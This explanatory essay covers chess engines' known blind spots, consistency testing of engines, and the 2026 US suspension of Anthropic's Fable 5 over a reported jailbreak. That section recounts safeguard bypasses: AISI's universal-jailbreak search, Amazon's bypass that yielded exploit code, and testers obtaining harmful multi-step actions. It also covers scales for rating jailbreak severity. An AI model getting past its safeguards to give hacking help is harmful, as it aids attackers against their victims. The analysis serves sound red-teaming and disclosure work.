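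Commentators treated the game as proof of a familiar weakness. The French grandmaster Joel Lautier, in *Kasparov Trounces Computer Foe* (2003), was amazed that computers could play so strongly and then produce "silly moves like today". Mueller, who annotated the game, thought Fritz might have made the losing move as early as move seven, because the position was then closed and the program "does not understand it at all". ChessBase's retrospective *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (3)* concluded that the match had shed no new light on computer chess, since the machine had won and lost in the usual ways.

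The method was also unreliable. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* says that Kasparov got the kind of closed position he wanted in that game too, but blundered when short of time. The match ended 2–2. Mueller's notes rate Kasparov at 2830 and Fritz at 2807, so Kasparov's win shows that a program could reach the level of the world's best player while playing one kind of position badly. Because the two were nearly equal, the win is not an example of a person beating a superhuman system.

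### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

By 2008 engines were stronger, and players had turned Kasparov's approach into something closer to an exploit. CK01008, in *HIKARU NAKAMURA CRUSHES COMPUTER*, remembers watching masters on the Internet Chess Club learn by trial and error how to close the position against engines, often just to get a draw. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, used the method to beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes per player.

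*Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how it worked:

1. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns had completely blocked the board.
2. He gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka's score rose, but it still had no way through.
3. As a draw under the fifty-move rule approached, Rybka made a pawn move to avoid it, which was a serious mistake.
4. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate on move 271.

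The third step turned a minor error into a loss. An engine scores a draw as zero. Rybka's score was well above zero because of its extra material, so it rated a bad pawn move above a draw. If Rybka had shuffled its pieces instead, its misjudgement would have lost it only half a point.

The short time limit probably does not make the win more impressive. After the Fritz match, Tim Harding had written in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* that faster games favour the machine, because players short of time make simple tactical mistakes. But a completely blocked board offers few tactics to miss, and Rybka was itself very short of time by the end. The published lessons from the game were mostly about chess, such as that rooks are worthless in closed positions, and did not suggest that Rybka was a weak player.

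Wins like this became rarer as engines improved. Zahavy and colleagues treat Nakamura as a notable exception and mention a later game in which he used similar tactics against the program Mittens but only drew.

The underlying misjudgement has lasted much longer than the wins. In April 2025 Stockfish, the engine that has won most of the main computer championships, played Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero. McShane reports that Stockfish scored its position as essentially a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Stockfish lost half a point but still won the match. Seventeen years after Rybka's defeat, a top engine could still mistake a fortress for a win, but it took another engine to exploit the mistake.

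### The Penrose position, 2017

In 2017 the Penrose Institute, a new research centre named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, published a chess position that it said would defeat computers. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has far more material, including three bishops, all on dark squares. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* quotes the institute as saying that a computer would normally consider this a win for Black, while an average player should see that a draw is possible.

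Futility Closet (2020) gives a simple explanation for the draw. Most of Black's pieces are stuck behind pawns on one side of the board. The bishops can move, but they cannot free the other pieces or checkmate White's king, which is safe on the light squares. Black can keep the bishops together so that the king cannot capture them, and after fifty moves the game is drawn.

Penrose concluded from this that the human mind achieves things "that even the most powerful supercomputer cannot", in remarks to The Telegraph that GE repeated. He has long argued that human thought is not entirely computational.

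Engine programmers were unimpressed by the Penrose puzzle. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a computer chess forum, one user called the position a bad test because all four king moves draw. An engine could therefore score the position completely wrongly and still play a correct move. The programmer H. G. Muller added that an Arduino Uno, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, could probably solve the puzzle with a suitable program.

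Zahavy and colleagues tested the claim with AlphaZero, which learns chess by playing against itself. They collected 53 positions: Penrose's puzzle, a second puzzle with a similar idea, fortresses, and variations on all of these. A program counted as solving a position if its score after searching was close to the true result. The table shows how often different engines succeeded. In the short search, conventional engines had two minutes and AlphaZero had a million simulated lines of play. In the long search, the limits were 20 minutes and 100 million simulations.

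| Engine | Solved with short search | Solved with long search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, current in 2017 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15, released in 2022 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1, a version of Stockfish that can detect fortresses | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 41% | 45% |
| AlphaZero, reduced training | 4% | not tested |

Stockfish improved a good deal in five years, but it still misjudged more than 40% of the test positions, even with 20 minutes for each. People chose or composed these positions to trick engines, so the figures are weak evidence of how it plays in ordinary games.

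The researchers then started half of the weaker AlphaZero's training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It learned to solve 51 of the 53, including Penrose's original. When they also varied how close the training positions were to the fifty-move limit, it solved all 53. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero had failed earlier because such positions almost never came up in its own games.

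They also tested whether training on some of the positions helped AlphaZero solve others. After training on a random 36 of the positions, AlphaZero solved 15 of the other 17. But when they withheld Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations and trained it on the rest, it solved only 2 of the 17 withheld positions. KataGo's training on ring positions had a similar result.

Varying an engine's experience also helped more generally. Zahavy and colleagues trained one network to act as ten players and rewarded nine of them for reaching different positions from the others. With a long search, at least one of the ten found the solution to 55% of the puzzles in the Penrose set, compared with 45% for ordinary AlphaZero, although none had trained on the puzzles. The group was also about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in matches when the researchers chose the best player for each opening.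 This fits Tseng and colleagues' suspicion that Go engines have blind spots because they train only against copies of themselves.

### Systematic searches for errors

Famous positions show only the flaws that somebody has noticed. Searching more widely is difficult because no person plays well enough to judge whether a modern engine's score is right. Researchers instead give an engine two positions that must have the same value and check whether its scores agree. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing.

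Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish 15 in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) by transforming more than 40,000 positions, for example by swapping the colours or turning the board round. They found "non-negligible deviations" in every kind of test.

Martin and colleagues reproduced these results but doubted that they mattered. The original study had searched only 10 plies deep, and many of its positions were random arrangements that would never occur in a game. In the colour-swapping test, about 10% of the original positions failed even when the researchers allowed large differences between the two scores, compared with close to 1% of positions from real games. With a 20-ply search, failures in real positions were rarer still.

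Some large errors remained at that depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish gave White a slight advantage of 0.66. When the researchers swapped the colours, it should have given Black the same advantage, but it gave Black 2.17, which is usually enough to win. The two scores converged at a search depth of about 25 plies. For each of 200 sampled realistic positions, the researchers found a depth beyond which the disagreement disappeared.

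They traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. This order affects which lines it examines first and which it skips to save time. Making the order the same for both versions would slow the engine without improving its play, so the researchers called the behaviour "not a bug, but a feature". That conclusion is more convincing for shallow searches than for deep ones, because move order fully accounted for about 64% of the differences in real positions at ten plies but only about 5% at 20. Most of the remaining differences, however, were small or occurred when one side was already winning easily.

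In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran similar tests on Leela. They scored positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and counted a difference of more than 0.5 as severe.

| Test | Positions | Severe disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.03% |
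| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' pieces | 400,000 | less than 0.01% |

The second row amounts to about 120 positions. In one of them, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero.

Leela was examining only about 400 positions before each answer, which is enough for superhuman play but far fewer than it would examine in a serious match. Examining eight times as many cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program designed to search for positions that caused failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Both results resemble the findings in Go.

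*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that Stockfish failed these checks too. But Stockfish and Leela do not always fail on the same positions. Leela correctly evaluated the 2025 fortress that Stockfish misjudged, while Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) found that Stockfish did better on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed endgame. So a chess player can catch some errors by consulting both engines. Consulting a second program would have helped much less against the ring attack.

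### Whether people can still beat a top engine

Engines have become much stronger relative to top human players. In 2025, when Nakamura was ranked second in the world, he played a series of online blitz games against a version of Leela that started without one of its knights. McShane reports that Nakamura lost 14–2.

Giving human players more time has not made their games against Leela even. On 29 November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem faced Leela with 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money for a win or a draw. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook, normally a decisive disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of these, drew eight and lost five, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The players who beat it simplified the position and played almost perfectly. Leela had earlier won 39, drawn 11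 and lost nine blitz games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

People still report wins by the old method. *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position* credits a solid, closed opening for a win against the version of Stockfish built into the website Lichess. One game against a website's practice opponent is poor evidence about the engine at full strength. Nothing in recent chess resembles Pelrine's run of wins against Go engines.

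The difference arises partly because a fortress normally saves a draw from a losing position, while the ring attack captures a group large enough to decide the game. To win with a fortress, a person also needs the engine to take a bad risk. Both exploits require the right kind of position. Rybka's moves helped Nakamura block the board, but stronger engines are less likely to play such moves. Go attackers could produce rings from many positions, even against engines far above their level.

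The chess flaws did not stop engines from becoming stronger. *PAWN* (2026) gives the original Stockfish an estimated rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. By the Elo formula, the older version would score about 0.4 points in 100 games against the newer one.

Known flaws did not lower people's opinion of chess engines for long. Players used to question an engine's recommendations, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of how engines changed classical chess. In 2020, three years after the Penrose position became public, Stockfish 12 began to use a neural network to score positions and gained about 130 Elo points. According to the study, this "almost entirely removed that doubt", so players could treat a recommended move as the best one and concentrate on understanding it. In November 2026, *Zugwise* (2026), a system for reading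 handwritten chess records, still used Stockfish, now at version 19, as the strongest evaluation available.

The flaws did affect how people use engines. The players interviewed by Martin and colleagues distrust shallow searches, and Zahavy and colleagues cite the grandmaster Anish Giri as saying that top players rent powerful computers for their analysis instead of relying on free tools. This is sensible because more search usually corrects the flaw, though it would have helped less against the ring attack.

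Chess is therefore good evidence that an engine can keep a known flaw for decades while getting stronger, but weaker evidence that top chess engines are safe from a determined attacker. Méndez, Fluri and their colleagues searched for positions that an engine scores inconsistently, which is much easier than training an opponent to steer whole games towards the engine's mistakes. KataGo also seemed secure until researchers trained an adversary against it.

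## Jailbreaks and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

When a chess engine evaluates a fortress as a win, it is playing badly, whereas a jailbroken language model usually works about as well as before but helps someone its developer meant to turn away. Discovering a jailbreak can therefore shift beliefs about risk in the opposite direction from seeing an engine lose a game. In June 2026, the discovery of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model for the first time.

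### What a jailbreak is evidence of

A jailbreak lowers trust in the safeguard, but it may raise estimates of the model's capability. If a model refuses every request to write attack software, outsiders can't tell whether it is able to write any. A jailbreak that gets it to produce working attack software shows that it is.

A rough formula for the effect on misuse danger is

added misuse danger = *u* × *b*

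where *u* is the harm attackers could do with the unrestricted model beyond what they can already do with other tools, and *b* is the chance that they get past the safeguards. Suppose *u* is 1 for a chatbot that mostly repeats what a search engine would find, and 100 for a model that can break into well-defended networks. A jailbreak that raises *b* from 50% to 100% for the chatbot adds 0.5 to the danger. One that raises *b* from 5% to 10% for the stronger model adds 5, ten times as much, even though its safeguards are still far better. The numbers are invented, but they show why a small hole in a good safeguard can matter more than the complete failure of a bad one.

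People learn less from news of a jailbreak if they were expecting one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that probably no one could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Suppose someone thinks the safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that researchers would find some bypass within a week 95% of the time if the safeguards are strong and always if they are weak. News of a bypass then raises the probability that the safeguards are weak from 50% to only about 51%. If the same person expects researchers to find a universal jailbreak in that week 20% of the time with strong safeguards and 80% of the time with weak ones, news of a universal jailbreak raises the probability from 50% to 80%. How widely a jailbreak works and how much effort it took to find are therefore much better evidence about the safeguards than the fact that it exists.

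A bypass also exists before anyone reports it, and a developer who hears of it privately can repair it. The report may therefore raise estimates of the danger just as the danger starts to fall.

### How reactions changed after 2023

In 2023 people often treated jailbreaks as embarrassments for the company that made the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the early language models trivial to jailbreak and describes a prompt from ChatGPT's first months that worked on almost any forbidden subject. In the formula, *b* was close to 1 but *u* was small.

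Safeguards have since become harder to break. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, could bypass every system it examined. But Computer Weekly reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported a defence for which nobody had found a universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours.

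The lead did not last. In February, AISI developed a stronger way to search for jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours.

A comparison by the bug-bounty company 0DIN still suggests that each new model resisted jailbreaks better than the last. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before it had finished testing. 0DIN's business depends on jailbreaks, so it has little reason to exaggerate the fall.

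Meanwhile, the models had become much more useful to attackers. Anthropic had said repeatedly that its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release because of their hacking skills. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a system that can find unknown vulnerabilities in code that experts had studied for decades and combine them into a working attack without help. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. Fable 5 was the company's attempt to offer a model of this class to everyone else.

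### From release to restoration

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 in advance and approved its release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9.

On the same day, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's testing of safeguards, announced "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Davies as saying that two people needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. In two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row.

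Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were also testing the model. They found their own bypass and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

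On Friday, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. People close to the company say it had 90 minutes and received no details. At 5:21 that afternoon, a letter arrived from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

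Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement. The government made its first concession on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick reported "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list of approved organisations had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

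For a few days, the government allowed selected organisations to use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the version with more. That makes sense if officials were judging the users as well as the model, because safeguards matter most when a developer doesn't know who the users are.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then the company had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

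The repair, like the first one for KataGo, works very well against the attack that prompted it. Its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would block variations that nobody had tried when Anthropic trained the classifier.

Lutnick attached conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

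### The government's reasons

In his first letter, Lutnick gave a reason with no obvious connection to jailbreaks. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, notes that he didn't explain why this made restrictions necessary.

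Officials talked about the jailbreak mainly to reporters. One told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Politico also quoted an official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The most serious technical claim appears in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, where officials say Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

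Much of the official case was about Anthropic's behaviour. Officials said they had warned the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, and that the company then dismissed their concerns. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". People close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

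There were also older worries about who had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that China might use the model or copy its abilities. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having Chinese ties. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

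This background helps explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way past Fable 5's safeguards is not new evidence about Mythos 5, which has fewer of them, but a fear that the wrong people had access would apply to both models. The background also makes the government's reaction weaker evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous. If part of the government already wanted controls, it might have imposed them after even a modest finding.

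Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and when members asked who had made it, he pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion of the safeguards correctly, the evaluation must have been based on something else, such as the model's capability or who might get hold of it.

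### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, "essentially halt all new model deployments".

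By June 30, Anthropic had more detailed results showing that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic lists could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service would have gained nothing from this output.

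Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it was losing revenue every day, had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and chose and ran these tests itself. But some people without its financial interest reached similar conclusions. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of Amazon's tests by Katie Moussouris, a security expert. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some, and turning the model's output into test scripts took several manual steps. Moussouris thought it was absurd to treat this as dangerous, since repairing code is a basic part of defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

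Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should concentrate on making computer systems harder to attack. He said he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. His example supports the claim that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, but it also gives reason to worry about AI models in general.

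Critics found Anthropic's defence awkward because the company had spent months telling people that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and was now arguing that its public version had done nothing special. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called Fable 5 "the supposed safe version" and said that people had got round its restrictions within days. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also rejected an earlier public claim of a jailbreak, saying the researcher had not got past its classifiers.

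Anthropic's two positions are compatible, because the safeguards exist to separate the dangerous skills from the ordinary ones. It is harder to tell whether Amazon's technique could have reached the dangerous skills. Researchers can easily check a model's results on known and planted vulnerabilities, but those results can't show whether the model would find a vulnerability that nobody else can. Weaker models would probably have matched Fable 5 on these tests whether the bypass was trivial or gave access to every skill. Anthropic's comparison is therefore good evidence that the reported outputs were harmless, but much weaker evidence that the technique was harmless.

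A better test would apply the technique to hard targets and compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5. Officials told Fox Business that the technique exposed all the abilities specific to Mythos, while Anthropic says it exposed none of them. The officials were right if Fable 5 found nearly as much as Mythos 5, and Anthropic was right if it found only vulnerabilities that Opus can also find. Neither side's public statements include such results.

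AISI's work is better evidence about the safeguards than Amazon's, because its testers got harmful answers and sometimes harmful actions, while Amazon's bypass, as Anthropic describes it, produced routine defensive work. On June 12 Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since AISI had claimed only progress towards one. But progress that fast should have reduced confidence that none existed. AISI's result was public three days before the models went offline, and CNAS notes that Anthropic had reported it in the document released with the model. It is unclear whether the result influenced the order.

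The shutdown also interrupted some of the people looking for flaws. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that AISI could not help Anthropic fix vulnerabilities in a model that foreigners were not allowed to use.

### Politics and law

Anthropic's history with the administration made it easy to suspect a political motive. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulation in its favour. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. Reuters described that step as retaliation. Herrera and Nolan write that the quarrel deepened hostility towards Anthropic among the president's technology advisers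 and created the conditions for the June order.

Other facts fit a purely political explanation less well. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. It also asked OpenAI, whose chief executive sat beside the president at a summit that month, to hold back the full release of GPT-5.6. Ben Murphy, a Harvard Law Review editor, blamed incompetence, writing on X that a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release. Suspicion of Anthropic, poor preparation and a real fear of cyberattacks could all have contributed, and an official who already distrusted the company would have been quicker to conclude that a jailbreak was dangerous.

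Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States apply to the release of technology, such as source code, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees only its answers. The government might reply that a rival could train a copy on a great many answers, but under the department's own rules the mere possibility of extracting a technology has not counted as releasing it. Also, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

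In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated June 18, members of Congress asked for the factual basis for finding an unacceptable military intelligence risk and whether the department had followed the required consultation process. A lawsuit challenged the order five days later. The legal objections and the suspicions about motive make the suspension poor evidence that the jailbreak was severe, though they don't show that it was harmless.

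### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing to rate jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal, depending on how far a technique gets past the classifiers. The company had given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin, so that a jailbreak could breach the edge of that margin without reaching anything dangerous. It classified every bypass reported by the end of June as minor.

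Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic calls this minor because weaker models could write the same code, so its verdict depends on what other models can do as well as on what the safeguard let through. The label fits badly with the fuller description of the safeguards that Anthropic published in July. In it, the company classes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can also find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk, and says it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

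The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale makes that comparison explicit. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level is determined by the sum of its scores on four criteria. The table applies these criteria to the reported bypass, using the accounts of Anthropic and Moussouris.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The reported bypass |
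|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Zero: every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Low to moderate: it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker with the technique needs little skill or effort | Low: people had to do several steps by hand |
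| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Low when Amazon reported it privately, high once the press had described it |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so on this evidence the bypass is CJS-0. If the account that officials gave Fox Business is right and the technique opened all the hacking abilities of a Mythos model, it would score at or near the top for both capability gain and breadth. The scale doesn't settle the dispute, but it reduces most of it to what an attacker could do with the bypass that they couldn't do without it, which an experiment could test.

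As the last row of the table shows, the government's suspension of the model had the odd effect of making an obscure bypass famous. Amazon had reported the technique confidentially, but within days Anthropic had outlined it in public and security experts were discussing it in detail. But nobody could use it on Fable 5 while the model was offline.

#### What the scale leaves out

Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

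That is a sensible way to measure the harm a single jailbreak adds, but it doesn't measure the overall danger of AI. If several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the others offer. Every jailbreak could then score zero even though attackers can do far more than they could a year earlier. Anyone estimating the overall danger also has to track how the baseline changes.

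To guard against some other kinds of underestimate, the draft lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has no quick repair or exposes a new vulnerability in important software. This matters in a case like Amazon's, where the outputs were harmless but the reach of the technique was in dispute.

CNAS suggested four slightly different criteria in an analysis published a few days before Anthropic's proposal. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself. AISI's results show why depth might deserve its own score. Its testers first got answers to single questions, then needed two more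 days to get a few harmful actions, and a real intrusion would usually require many such actions.

The two proposals also differ over who should score jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from different companies and choose a response to match its severity. Adam Gleave, whose group found the weakness in Go engines, also tests language models for their makers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, complains that companies listen to testers' reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act, which is a good reason not to leave scoring to developers. Government scoring would have its own difficulty, since in June officials had to answer a technical question while they were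 in a dispute with Anthropic.

### What followed

Anthropic opened a programme that lets outside researchers submit possible jailbreaks that would allow people to use Fable 5 for hacking, and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. As of June 30, it knew of no universal jailbreak, though it expected researchers to find some eventually.

On July 29 Gleave's organisation launched an independent leaderboard that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. These estimates are more informative than a report that somebody has found a jailbreak, and they can show whether safeguards are improving. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Attackers can choose the cheapest model to jailbreak that is good enough for their purpose, so strengthening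 Fable 5 would do little to protect anyone if a similar model were easy to jailbreak.

The idea of a severity score has spread beyond Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software faults to fix first. The commentary argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, and that the software industry took two decades to learn this. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, proposed a similar rating system. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily people can deploy it, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four.

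Government procedure changed less. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* faults the government for having no plan for such a case. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order before Lutnick sent it. Kessler said none of them had to, because a private letter to one company does not go through the same process as a licence application. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policies through such letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warns that the terms of the settlement still need careful scrutiny.

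Kessler treated the episode as a precedent. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. Those tools work best on American companies. Isaac Harris, who heads a nonprofit that studies AI and national security, told Thomas and colleagues it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

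## Experiments on how people judge AI after seeing it fail

The officials who restricted Fable 5, and the security experts who objected, had to judge a whole model from one bypass. People make similar but smaller judgements whenever a chatbot gets something wrong, and psychologists and economists have studied these in controlled experiments. Most of the experiments measure whether people still think an AI system is competent or still want to use it, and very few measure whether people think it is dangerous.

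In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that after people see an adviser make mistakes, they turn away from it more if it is an algorithm than if it is a person. They called this pattern algorithm aversion. When people don't know how either has performed, they have no preference between them, as Longoni, Cian and Kyung explain in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). Later studies found that the difference disappeared when the algorithm could learn, and that people often preferred algorithms for numerical estimates.

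Most of these experiments used simple prediction tools, but language models fail in stranger ways. For example, an early version of ChatGPT passed a business-school exam but could not count the r's in "strawberry".

### Mistakes that people find easy to avoid

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge such mistakes by a rule that works well for other people. Suppose a strong maths student gets an easy problem wrong 2% of the time and a weak student 20% of the time, while on a hard problem the figures are 60% and 90%. The likelihood ratios in favour of "weak" are then

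easy mistake: 20% / 2% = 10

hard mistake: 90% / 60% = 1.5

A teacher who began with no idea whether the student was strong or weak should be 91% sure of weakness after an easy mistake, but only 60% sure after a hard one. The rule misleads when the teacher applies it to a machine that finds different things difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux call this projection and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

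Here *λ* is the degree of projection. Someone with a *λ* of 1 assumes that AI finds hard exactly what people find hard.

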